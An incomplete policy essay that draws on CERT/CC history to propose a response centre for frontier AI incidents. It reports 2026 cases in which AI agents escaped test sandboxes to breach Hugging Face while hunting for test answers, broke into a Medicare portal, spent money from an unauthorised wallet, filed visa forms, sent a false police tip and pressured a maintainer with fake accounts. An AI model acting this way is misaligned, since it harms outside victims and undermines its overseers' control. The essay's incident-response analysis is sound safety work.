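# Designing an emergency response centre for frontier AI incidents

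## Emergency response centres and the CERT/CC model

An emergency response centre for AI incidents is a standing body that takes reports when an advanced AI system causes serious harm or seems about to, brings together the people who can stop it, and warns others at risk. It deals with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent, a model connected to tools so that it can act as well as write, may break into computers that its operator never meant it to touch. Thieves may copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and run it outside the developer's control. People may also discover that a model already in wide use can do something dangerous that its tests missed.

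Computer security has had emergency response centres since 1988, when an American defence agency set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT stands for "computer emergency response team". CERT/CC is the natural model for an AI centre, but the conditions in which it developed only partly hold for frontier AI, so anyone who wants to copy it should know why it worked.

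### What a response team does

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines an incident as an event that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that breaks or threatens to break security rules. This clearly covers an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's server, but not the discovery that a model can help design a weapon, because no computer has been harmed. An AI centre would therefore need a wider definition.

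A response team's work follows a fairly fixed order. When someone reports a problem, the team checks that the report is genuine, works out how serious the problem is and asks who else has it. It then finds the people who can fix it, often the software's maker, keeps them in touch with the affected sites and warns sites not yet hit. Afterwards it records what happened so that it can handle the next case faster. Nelson and colleagues point out that writing up the lessons at the end suited a time when incidents were rare and over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they advise teams to share what they learn as soon as they learn it.

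A computer security incident response team (CSIRT), also called a CERT, may serve one company or a whole country. A coordination centre such as CERT/CC mostly puts other people in touch and leaves the repairs to them.

Several other kinds of organisation do related work. An ISAC, or information sharing and analysis centre, lets members in one sector, such as banking or electricity, share news of threats. A regulator can legally demand documents, give orders or impose fines, which makes companies careful about what they tell it. Safety institutes are government bodies that test frontier models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US centre CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026. They have technical staff and some access to models, but their testing is planned in advance, unlike emergency response. These roles overlap in practice, since a regulator can run a hotline and an ISAC can staff a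 night desk, but of these organisations only a CERT has handling ongoing emergencies as its main job.

### The worm of November 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, began to spread across the Internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of incident response, reports that its author, a graduate student named Robert Morris, had meant it as a harmless experiment. The worm got in through flaws in two common UNIX programs, sendmail (which routes mail) and fingerd (which looks up users). It also guessed passwords and exploited links between machines that accepted logins from each other without a password. It destroyed no files, but it copied itself until the machines had little capacity left for anything else.

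Nobody was responsible for counting the computers the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report to Congress by its audit office, the General Accounting Office, traces that figure to an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Someone then applied that proportion to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked around estimated 1,000 to 3,000.

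Experts understood the worm quickly but had more difficulty telling everyone else. According to the hour-by-hour record in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), the University of California, Berkeley, noticed the attack at 10 p.m. Eastern time and fixed the sendmail flaw by 4 a.m. A warning that someone at Harvard posted at 3.34 a.m. took 26 hours to reach MIT. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had no UNIX expert on site, got conflicting advice and did not receive the first patch until Thursday evening. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory installed the sendmail fix on a test machine, but the worm quickly reinfected it.

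GAO found that users did not know whom to tell, and that many sites protected themselves by leaving the network, which also cut them off from news of the fixes. Sites also could not check where a fix came from, and Slayton and Clarke recount that people on the phone wondered whether the patch they were being offered was itself a virus. The experts beat the worm through what the IETF's *Helminthiasis of the Internet* calls the "old boy network", in which people asked friends who either knew the answer or could name somebody who did. It also helped that some UNIX specialists happened to be in Berkeley for a workshop that week.

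Two officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the network's forerunner, spent 72 hours passing messages between Berkeley and MIT. One of them, William Scherlis, then wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team", according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). On 8 November more than 75 researchers and officials met to review the attack. The first of their 11 recommendations was a coordination centre with 24-hour service. Six days later DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon. The agency and the institute started CERT/CC on what Slayton and Clarke describe as "a handshake agreement". CERT/CC was publicly announced in December and received its first call that night.

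### How CERT/CC worked

By the end of the first week, Richard Pethia, the manager in charge, had found four colleagues, all part-time and some with no background in security. His administrative assistant joined them after seeing what the phone work involved, and later became a leader in helping other teams get started. The team covered phones and e-mail in shifts around the clock, took down the details and passed them to specialists who kept more regular hours.

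This division of labour was deliberate. When DARPA (1988) announced the centre, it explained that the Internet had too many kinds of machine for any one organisation to keep all the expertise in house, so the Pittsburgh centre was to coordinate experts who worked elsewhere. By mid-1989 the centre had a core of five people and more than 100 specialists on call, whom DeHart (1989), a member of its staff, describes as volunteers. Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the host institute's magazine, reports over 600 contacts in industry, government and research, and observes that the greatest difficulties in an emergency are often in communication rather than technique.

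CERT/CC had no authority over anyone and could only make recommendations. Its officials told GAO that they would have to earn enough credibility for people to act on these. It helped that the host institute already had close ties to the Defense Department, industry and researchers. Discretion also helped, because organisations that have suffered a break-in often keep quiet for fear of losing their customers' confidence, as Pethia told a US Senate subcommittee in 1996. The centre accepted reports by encrypted mail and kept its information in a secure repository. A body without powers depends on this kind of trust, and a later dispute over the anonymity network Tor damaged trust in CERT/CC.

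The centre published advisories, notices that described a flaw and what to do about it. Pethia testified that, "in the absence of a major threat", CERT/CC did not disclose a flaw until someone had developed a repair or a workaround. By the time of his testimony, it had issued 119 advisories, each sent directly to more than 100,000 sites.

Waiting for the fix still leaves a danger, because intruders can learn from a published fix where the hole is. Berkeley sent out a patch for ftpd, a file-transfer program, in October 1988. Over the next two months, intruders used that hole to enter Lawrence Livermore, on machines whose vendor had not yet supplied a patch, and the Mitre Corporation, on a computer its staff had missed. CERT/CC's first advisory concerned a hole in ftpd.

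The CERT Coordination Center's own statistics give the early caseload:

| Year | Incidents reported | Mail messages received | Hotline calls received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 (from November) | 6 | 539 | no count |
| 1989 | 132 | 2,867 | no count |
| 1990 | 252 | 4,448 | no count |
| 1991 | 406 | 9,629 | no count |
| 1992 | 773 | 14,463 | 1,995 |
| 1993 | 1,334 | 21,267 | 2,282 |
| 1994 | 2,341 | 29,580 | 3,664 |
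| 1995 | 2,412 | 32,084 | 3,428 |

In 1995, CERT/CC received only nine or ten hotline calls a day, compared with nearly 90 messages. Staff had asked sites to write instead of calling because written details let them give better help. The incident counts are hard to interpret because one "incident" could involve a single site or thousands, and some lasted more than a year. Growth in the count nearly stopped in 1995, which the centre attributed partly to other teams taking reports and partly to its own staff getting better at recognising when several reports belonged to one attack. The annual count later rose to 137,529 in 2003, according to a copy of the figures on the news site CDRinfo. The centre then stopped publishing the count and looked for "more meaningful metrics". An AI centre that uses the number of incidents it handles to show its value will probably have the same problem.

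### What GAO thought was missing

When GAO reported in June 1989, CERT/CC was seven months old. GAO approved of it and did not think it was enough.

Part of the problem was that many of the people who ran the computers were researchers who did so part-time, and some lacked the skill to recognise an attack or apply a fix. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had also reportedly not supplied patches for the two holes it used. A customer who waited for the next regular release might wait six to nine months. Officials at one large vendor said patching was difficult because a single flaw meant writing about 12 different patches, a hasty patch could open a new hole, and they did not always know who their customers were.

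CERT/CC could press for action on these problems but could not settle them. GAO wanted a "focal point" above the response teams, an interagency group under the President's Science Advisor that would set security policy for the whole Internet, including a policy on fixes. On operations, the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) had similarly called for a national centre, modelled on the Pittsburgh prototype, that would be staffed day and night and able to vouch for the source of a fix and reach senior decision makers.

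GAO also worried that the new response teams would duplicate one another's work. The Department of Energy had begun setting up its own team in February 1989, and others were planned.

### The WANK worm and FIRST

In October 1989, the WANK worm (Worms Against Nuclear Killers) infected computers around the world on DECnet, a different kind of network from the Internet. Specialists at several sites analysed it separately, and small errors kept them from realising that they were all studying the same worm. Slayton and Clarke report that responders later thought they could have moved faster with a way to share findings among people they trusted.

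DARPA had always intended there to be more than one centre. Pethia explained that the model assumed many teams, each close enough to its own users to know their machines and win their trust. But the teams had different funders, rules and reporting duties, and language and time zones caused further difficulties, according to the history of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). FIRST began in 1990 as an alliance of eleven teams, nine of them US government agencies. *The computer emergency response team system (CERT-System)* (1991), a paper from Lawrence Livermore, gives the alliance's purpose as sharing information and working out common strategies against threats. The members adopted the name FIRST in 1992 because the old name made the group sound like an extension of the Pittsburgh centre.

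FIRST set rules for admitting new members because trust based on friendship did not extend to strangers. An existing member had to nominate each applicant. The applicant then described whom it served and how it communicated securely, and two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve it. By 1996 the forum had more than 50 members. Like CERT/CC, it could not give orders, but it supplied much of the coordination that GAO had asked for.

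### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

CERT/CC could manage with five people and no powers largely because ownership of the 1988 Internet was dispersed. The Internet consisted of more than 500 independently run networks, and each site looked after its own computers. CERT/CC could therefore work by giving advice, and a site that ignored it did little to delay the others. The victims of an AI incident are just as scattered, since an agent can break into anybody's server, but control of the model is concentrated. A few developers train the leading models and mostly run them on machines they control, so if one declines to help, a response centre has nobody else to ask. Models with published weights are the exception. Anyone may be running a copy, so the centre is in a similar position to CERT/CC in 1988, except that it has no list of who is running them.

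Outsiders in 1988 could also analyse the worm themselves, because every infected machine held a copy. MIT and Berkeley had both turned it back into readable code by Friday morning. It was partly luck that Berkeley distributed the version of UNIX on which the attacked programs ran, and had the source code. The specialists at the National Computer Security Center's meeting warned that for most commercial systems, often only the vendor had the necessary skills, because customers never saw the source code.

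Frontier AI looks much more like that closed case. Outside researchers can show that a certain prompt gets round a public model's safeguards, but they cannot examine a model that a developer uses only in-house. If an agent breaks into a system, the victim has traces on its own servers, but the developer or the customer who ran the agent holds the record of its instructions and steps. Rerunning the agent may reveal little about what happened, since the same model can behave differently on the same task. Most of the people who know a given model well work for the company that made it. The most useful precedent is probably the meeting's proposal for a response team whose members, including vendors' staff, would agree in advance to come when called.

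In 1988 the hard part of patching was getting the fix to thousands of sites and persuading them to install it. A developer that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once, or switch it off, which no UNIX vendor could do. But it is much less clear what to change. Disabling one feature closed the hole in sendmail, whereas retraining a model or putting a filter in front of it may only make the bad behaviour rarer, and neither affects a stolen copy. CERT/CC usually held back a warning until the repair was ready, which depended on a repair being possible. An AI centre often could not count on one, and would have to time its warnings by other factors, such as how many people already know about the problem and whether those it warns can protect themselves.

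## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how they were handled

In 2026, AI agents broke into or interfered with the systems of an AI hosting company, several government agencies and a city police force, although nobody had told them to. Most of these cases were control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach the limits its operator set. They mostly happened while developers were training or testing models, often with weaker safeguards than the public versions have. No customer was watching, and the developers sometimes found out months later.

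Designers of a response centre can test their plans against these cases by asking what the centre would have known on each date and whom it could have called. The cases test only part of the centre's work, because none involved stolen weights or a newly discovered danger in a model already in wide use.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents got out of that environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish. They were looking for the answers to the test. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and by 13 July the agents had run commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. They took less than 13 hours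 to get from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Staff closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. They could tell that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose. The commercial models they first tried to use for analysis refused to process the attack records, because the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that they could run on their own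 machines, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had exposed its data. Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages to the test machines. Responders began shutting down the tests five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and taken control of a machine in OpenAI's own research systems.

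On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it already had, because someone had used them in the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. Staff reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped by 23 July, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

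The first signs came more than six weeks before the break-in. Agents first reached the internet on 26 May, and on the same day they were writing files to Hugging Face through a user account. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams saw part of this in late May, when it noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and had internet access that the rules did not allow. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out Artifactory. The security team opened an incident, closed the route it knew about, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, but its leaders did not know what the other team had seen. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuild. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded that with hindsight some early signals "could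 have triggered an earlier response".

It is still unclear why the sighting in May never reached the people who needed it, and OpenAI was still reviewing the question in August. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes both the sighting and the outage.

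### The Medicare statistics portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government system without anyone knowing. The fullest timeline is in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June, Australian time. It retrieved public and non-public data and read parts of the portal's program files. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

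OpenAI discovered the breach by reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had a written record of the case by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, by e-mailing an address for public reports of security problems. Staff checked that inbox once a day. They missed the message on the day it arrived and opened it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after OpenAI had sent it. On Monday they began checking whether the reported vulnerability was real. The agency also had a security operations centre staffed around the clock, but OpenAI had written to the public inbox.

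By 15 September Services Australia had confirmed the security hole and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until nine days after OpenAI's e-mail. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first message, but Services Australia did not ask for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Guardian.

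OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. It accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. By September the attack was over, and the remaining work was to fix the vulnerability, which the agency's staff did themselves. Until then, anyone else who found it could have used it. When the government made the breach public, it was also unsure whether three more of its systems had been compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

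### OpenAI's published cases

The review that found the Medicare breach also found many other problems. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models during training or testing and promised to disclose such cases more systematically. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* lists invented data, actions taken without permission and attempts to hide mistakes.

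By mid-October the series had grown to 19 cases, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases "critical". In one, an agent got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In the other, an agent looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. A third agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it on 26 June. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

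The number of cases probably reflects how hard OpenAI looked more than how its models compare with other companies' models. OpenAI still did not find everything. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, though it found no sign that they had reached anything non-public. On the same day the research lab Transluce announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that Transluce had found data on the open web with new details of the agents' activities and passed it to OpenAI. Transluce had also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and several state governments,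 some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI.

### Security tests that reached real targets

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September, beginning nine days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. In each, a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the contact with real systems to a faulty set-up, in which the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation but the test machines were connected to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers might have installed it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta also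 acknowledged that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing.

In a separate incident in July, the same Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute was testing the model at the time, and had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The institute's paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published in October, reported that no harm had resulted. The institute later replayed the scenario to study why the model had acted as it did.

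The operator in this incident was a safety institute, an obvious candidate to host a response centre. A centre inside the institute would have had to investigate its own host, so it would have needed a way to hand the case to someone else.

### Visa forms and a false homicide tip

Two more Anthropic cases did little damage, but they show how easily an agent can reach a public service by accident. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents were supposed to practise on imitation websites. When these failed to load, the agents went to the State Department's live site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, some in May and the rest in August. In response, a White House task force on AI demanded that companies disclose unauthorised behaviour immediately and cooperate with law enforcement.

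On 18 July an Anthropic model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The message went to the spam folder (Wilson, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, 2026), and no detective acted on it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

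The spam filter contained this incident by luck. A similar message that got through could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person. By telling the police, Anthropic let them check that nobody had relied on the tip, though that check was more useful in July than in October.

### How long detection and notification took

The table shows how long the developer took to notice each incident and, separately, how long it then took to tell the affected party. A dash means the dates given above are not enough to work out the entry.

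| Incident | Date of event | Developer noticed | Affected party told | Event to detection | Detection to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 8 days | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | up to 54 days | at least 29 days |
| Payment from a cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | – | 67 to 96 days | – |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | – | 7 October | – | – (81 days for both together) |
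| Visa forms | May and August | – | – | – | – |
| Four Anthropic security tests | – | – | – (made public 30 July to 9 September) | – | – |
| UK AI Security Institute test | July | – | – | – | – |

The Hugging Face row makes OpenAI look quicker than it was, because the eight days are counted from the break-in. The agents had been on the internet since 26 May, and one team had seen signs of it soon afterwards. The one day between detection and notification also made little difference to Hugging Face, which had already contained the attack but still did not know who the attacker was.

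### Which delays a centre could have shortened

In the Medicare case, the prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know about it. No outside body could have told the company, because only staff at Services Australia might have noticed the breach, and they had not. OpenAI then spent 29 days preparing its account, and the news took another nine days to pass through the Australian government.

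A centre could have cut most of those 38 days. It could have taken a rough first report in August, which would have removed OpenAI's reason for waiting until it had the full story. It would also have known whom to call at Services Australia. During the Morris worm, too, people with urgent information did not know whom to tell. Fixing this requires only a phone number that someone answers and a current list of contacts. But the centre would still have depended on OpenAI choosing to call it or being legally required to. Whether existing reporting laws covered these events is a separate question.

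In the Hugging Face case, the time a centre could have gained is shorter and less certain. From 16 July, Hugging Face was publicly looking for an unknown attacker. OpenAI had dealt with a security incident on its Artifactory server less than two weeks earlier, and at some point Hugging Face found that server's name in its own records. A centre in touch with both companies might have connected the two incidents three or four days sooner. That could have stopped the agents before they took control of part of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July, but it would have been too late to protect Hugging Face. Protecting Hugging Face would have required a warning in May or early July, when OpenAI regarded the events as an internal fault, if it understood them at all. A centre would have heard about those events only if it also collected reports of near misses, which are events that create a foreseeable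 or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one.

Most of the remaining delay came from developers not knowing what their own agents had done. OpenAI already had the records, but nobody had searched them for this kind of behaviour. When it did, it found the Medicare breach within about three weeks of announcing its part in the Hugging Face attack. It has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluation traffic, so it should detect the next such case sooner. Late detection seems to have allowed agents to repeat the visa form filings. They filed some in May and more in August, and probably nobody had caught the first batch.

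A centre cannot read a developer's logs itself without powers that CERT/CC never had, but it can tell every other developer what to look for as soon as one finds a new kind of failure. Some of this happened informally in 2026, when Anthropic and Meta came forward within weeks of OpenAI. On 21 July, a centre could have sent the request to every developer, including any that preferred to keep quiet, and set a deadline for answers. It could also have taken up Transluce's unattributed cases. An outside lab can see that an agent has been probing a state government's website, but somebody has to ask each developer to check its records to find out whose agent it was.

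## Coordination bodies built or begun, 2024 to 2026

When OpenAI e-mailed a public inbox about the Medicare breach in September 2026, governments and companies had been setting up bodies and procedures for AI incidents for more than two years. Most of these were designed for attacks on AI systems, such as stealing data through a system or tampering with its training, but in the 2026 incidents AI systems carried out the attacks. The US government responded in October with voluntary practices and plans for a reporting process, which it was still working on in early December.

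### CISA's exercises and playbook

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the closest thing the United States has to a national CERT. According to Horizon's guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, CISA runs cyber defence for most of the civilian government and coordinates security guidance for 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

On 13 June 2024 CISA held the first federal exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from government and industry met at a Microsoft office in Virginia and spent four hours on a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system. CISA ran a second exercise that September and used both to develop a playbook, which it published in January 2025. The playbook sets out what a company should put in a voluntary report about an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one, and what CISA will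 do with the information.

Exercises like these are cheap and let people practise finding the right person to tell, the step that failed in the Medicare case. The playbook is less useful for the incidents of 2026 because it deals with cybersecurity. An agent that fills in visa forms on a live government website has not broken into anything, so a developer following the playbook would have had little reason to report it.

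Companies also want assurance that sharing information will not get them into legal trouble. US law protects them when they share data on cyber threats, but only under a stopgap that expires on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

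### The AI team at Carnegie Mellon

The Software Engineering Institute, which hosts CERT/CC, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) at the end of 2023. The team focuses on AI systems that matter to defence and national security. The lessons the institute published in 2024 are about coordinated disclosure, in which a coordinator privately tells a product's maker about a flaw and agrees with those involved when to publish it.

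CERT/CC has handled AI cases this way too. LeftoverLocals, made public in January 2024, was a flaw in graphics chips that let one program read what another had left in the chip's memory, including a chatbot's answers. The security firm Trail of Bits found it, CERT/CC brought the chipmakers together, and some of them issued fixes. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a notice about two jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that worked on chatbots from several competing companies. It could warn about these much as it would about a flaw shared by several versions of UNIX, but each developer had to find its own fix.

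In both cases, outsiders could demonstrate the problem on products that anyone could buy or use. They could rarely do this for the incidents of 2026. Still, Carnegie Mellon could add an AI team quickly because it already had a host, funders and an address where people knew to send reports.

The university also works on how organisations write up AI incidents. Turri (2026) presented that work in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* at a government workshop in May 2026. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, paid for it.

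### The AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, and gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security (CISA's parent department), the safety institute CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive notes that this would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief the government, and federal agencies could then warn businesses about new kinds of phishing, autonomous malware or weaknesses in models.

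More than six months later, on 3 February 2026, the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no launch date, according to Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, in Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen said officials were looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership and did not want to copy something companies already had. They also hoped to design it well enough that industry would not feel the need to start a parallel group later.

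GAO had also worried about duplication in 1989, but CERT/CC was already answering calls by then, probably because only one funder and one host had to agree. The AI-ISAC, by contrast, needed agreement among three government offices and an industry.

An ISAC serves its members, which also limits whom it could help. AI developers might well join, but the Philadelphia police or an Australian health agency probably would not. Organisations like these most need somebody to call, because they have no regular contact with AI developers.

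In August, a report proposed that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency (covered in Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Designation would open a range of federal services to the industry, give an AI-ISAC a recognised sector to serve, and make one agency clearly responsible for that sector.

### Sharing between developers

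The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying new capabilities, and flaws in their models and safeguards.

The agreement covers dangerous model capabilities, which CISA's playbook largely leaves out. If one developer discovers that its model can help with a biological weapon, its competitors may need to test their own models for the same ability, even though nobody has attacked a computer. Developers are also best able to act on such a warning. They may speak more freely to each other than to a regulator, although they compete and have commercial secrets to protect.

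But an agreement among developers does not oblige them to tell victims or the public. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). A response centre could use the forum to reach several developers at once, but it would need its own contacts with everyone else.

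### NIST's workshop and Japan's guide

On 14 May 2026 the standards agency NIST held a workshop on AI incident management. It had separate sessions for attacks on AI systems and for misuse and malfunction. Speakers included incident responders from CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services, a member of Google's crisis response staff and the director of the Frontier Model Forum. Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into two months later, sat on a panel about who is responsible for what when AI agents are involved.

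In the opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, NIST announced that it would update its cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI and write recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction, above all where they threaten national security or public safety. NIST had therefore recognised before the Hugging Face breach that its existing guidance did not fit every AI incident.

The slides also list existing guides, including an "Incident Response Approach Book" from Japan's AI Safety Institute, whose chief researcher, Nimura Kazuaki, spoke at the workshop. Such guides can help an organisation prepare, and a new response centre could borrow from them, but someone still has to answer calls and contact the developer.

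NIST announced its report on the workshop, IR 8621, on 2 November. More than 400 people had taken part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), and the report collects their views on current practice and its gaps. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for all AI.) The list of future work includes revising NIST's main guide to incident response, helping developers prepare for incidents, finding better ways to collect evidence and share information, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, users and the companies that deploy models. Until those responsibilities are clear, a response centre cannot be sure whether to call the company that trained an agent or the customer running it.

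### Executive order 14409

President Trump signed executive order 14409 in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called these abilities a "step function change". The main fear was that people would use such models to find holes in banks' and utilities' software faster than anyone could fix them.

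Under the order, as Horizon describes it, the Treasury will lead an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The clearinghouse will work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to scan software for vulnerabilities, check the findings and decide which patches should go out first. This resembles CERT/CC's work on advisories, but at much greater speed. It would help defenders fix software flaws quickly after a capability leak, when thieves or the public gain access to a model that can find those flaws, but it would not help anyone find out whose AI agent had broken into a server.

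The order also creates a voluntary framework for developers to share models with the government before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. NIST has only a consulting role, despite its work on incidents.

The administration showed companies the final framework in early August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It still contained no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before their release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. Officials did not let attendees copy or photograph the document, so companies had to rely on memory. An emergency procedure works only if the people on duty can look it up, though secrecy may make sense for the classified test.

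A national security memorandum that accompanied the order directs the government's personnel office to set up a vetted reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies can call on. This is closer to the early CERT/CC, which relied on more than 100 outside specialists in 1989. The reserve could do similar work for a response centre if its members had agreed in advance to be available in an emergency and had no conflict of interest with the developer concerned.

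### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which signed for xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not get into other systems in unintended ways.
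- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the other three.

The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their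 work.

If the companies keep these promises, incident response will probably benefit most from earlier detection, since late detection accounted for much of the delay in the Medicare case. But none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government or a victim about an incident, and an auditor who finds one would report it to the board.

### The Super Intelligence Force

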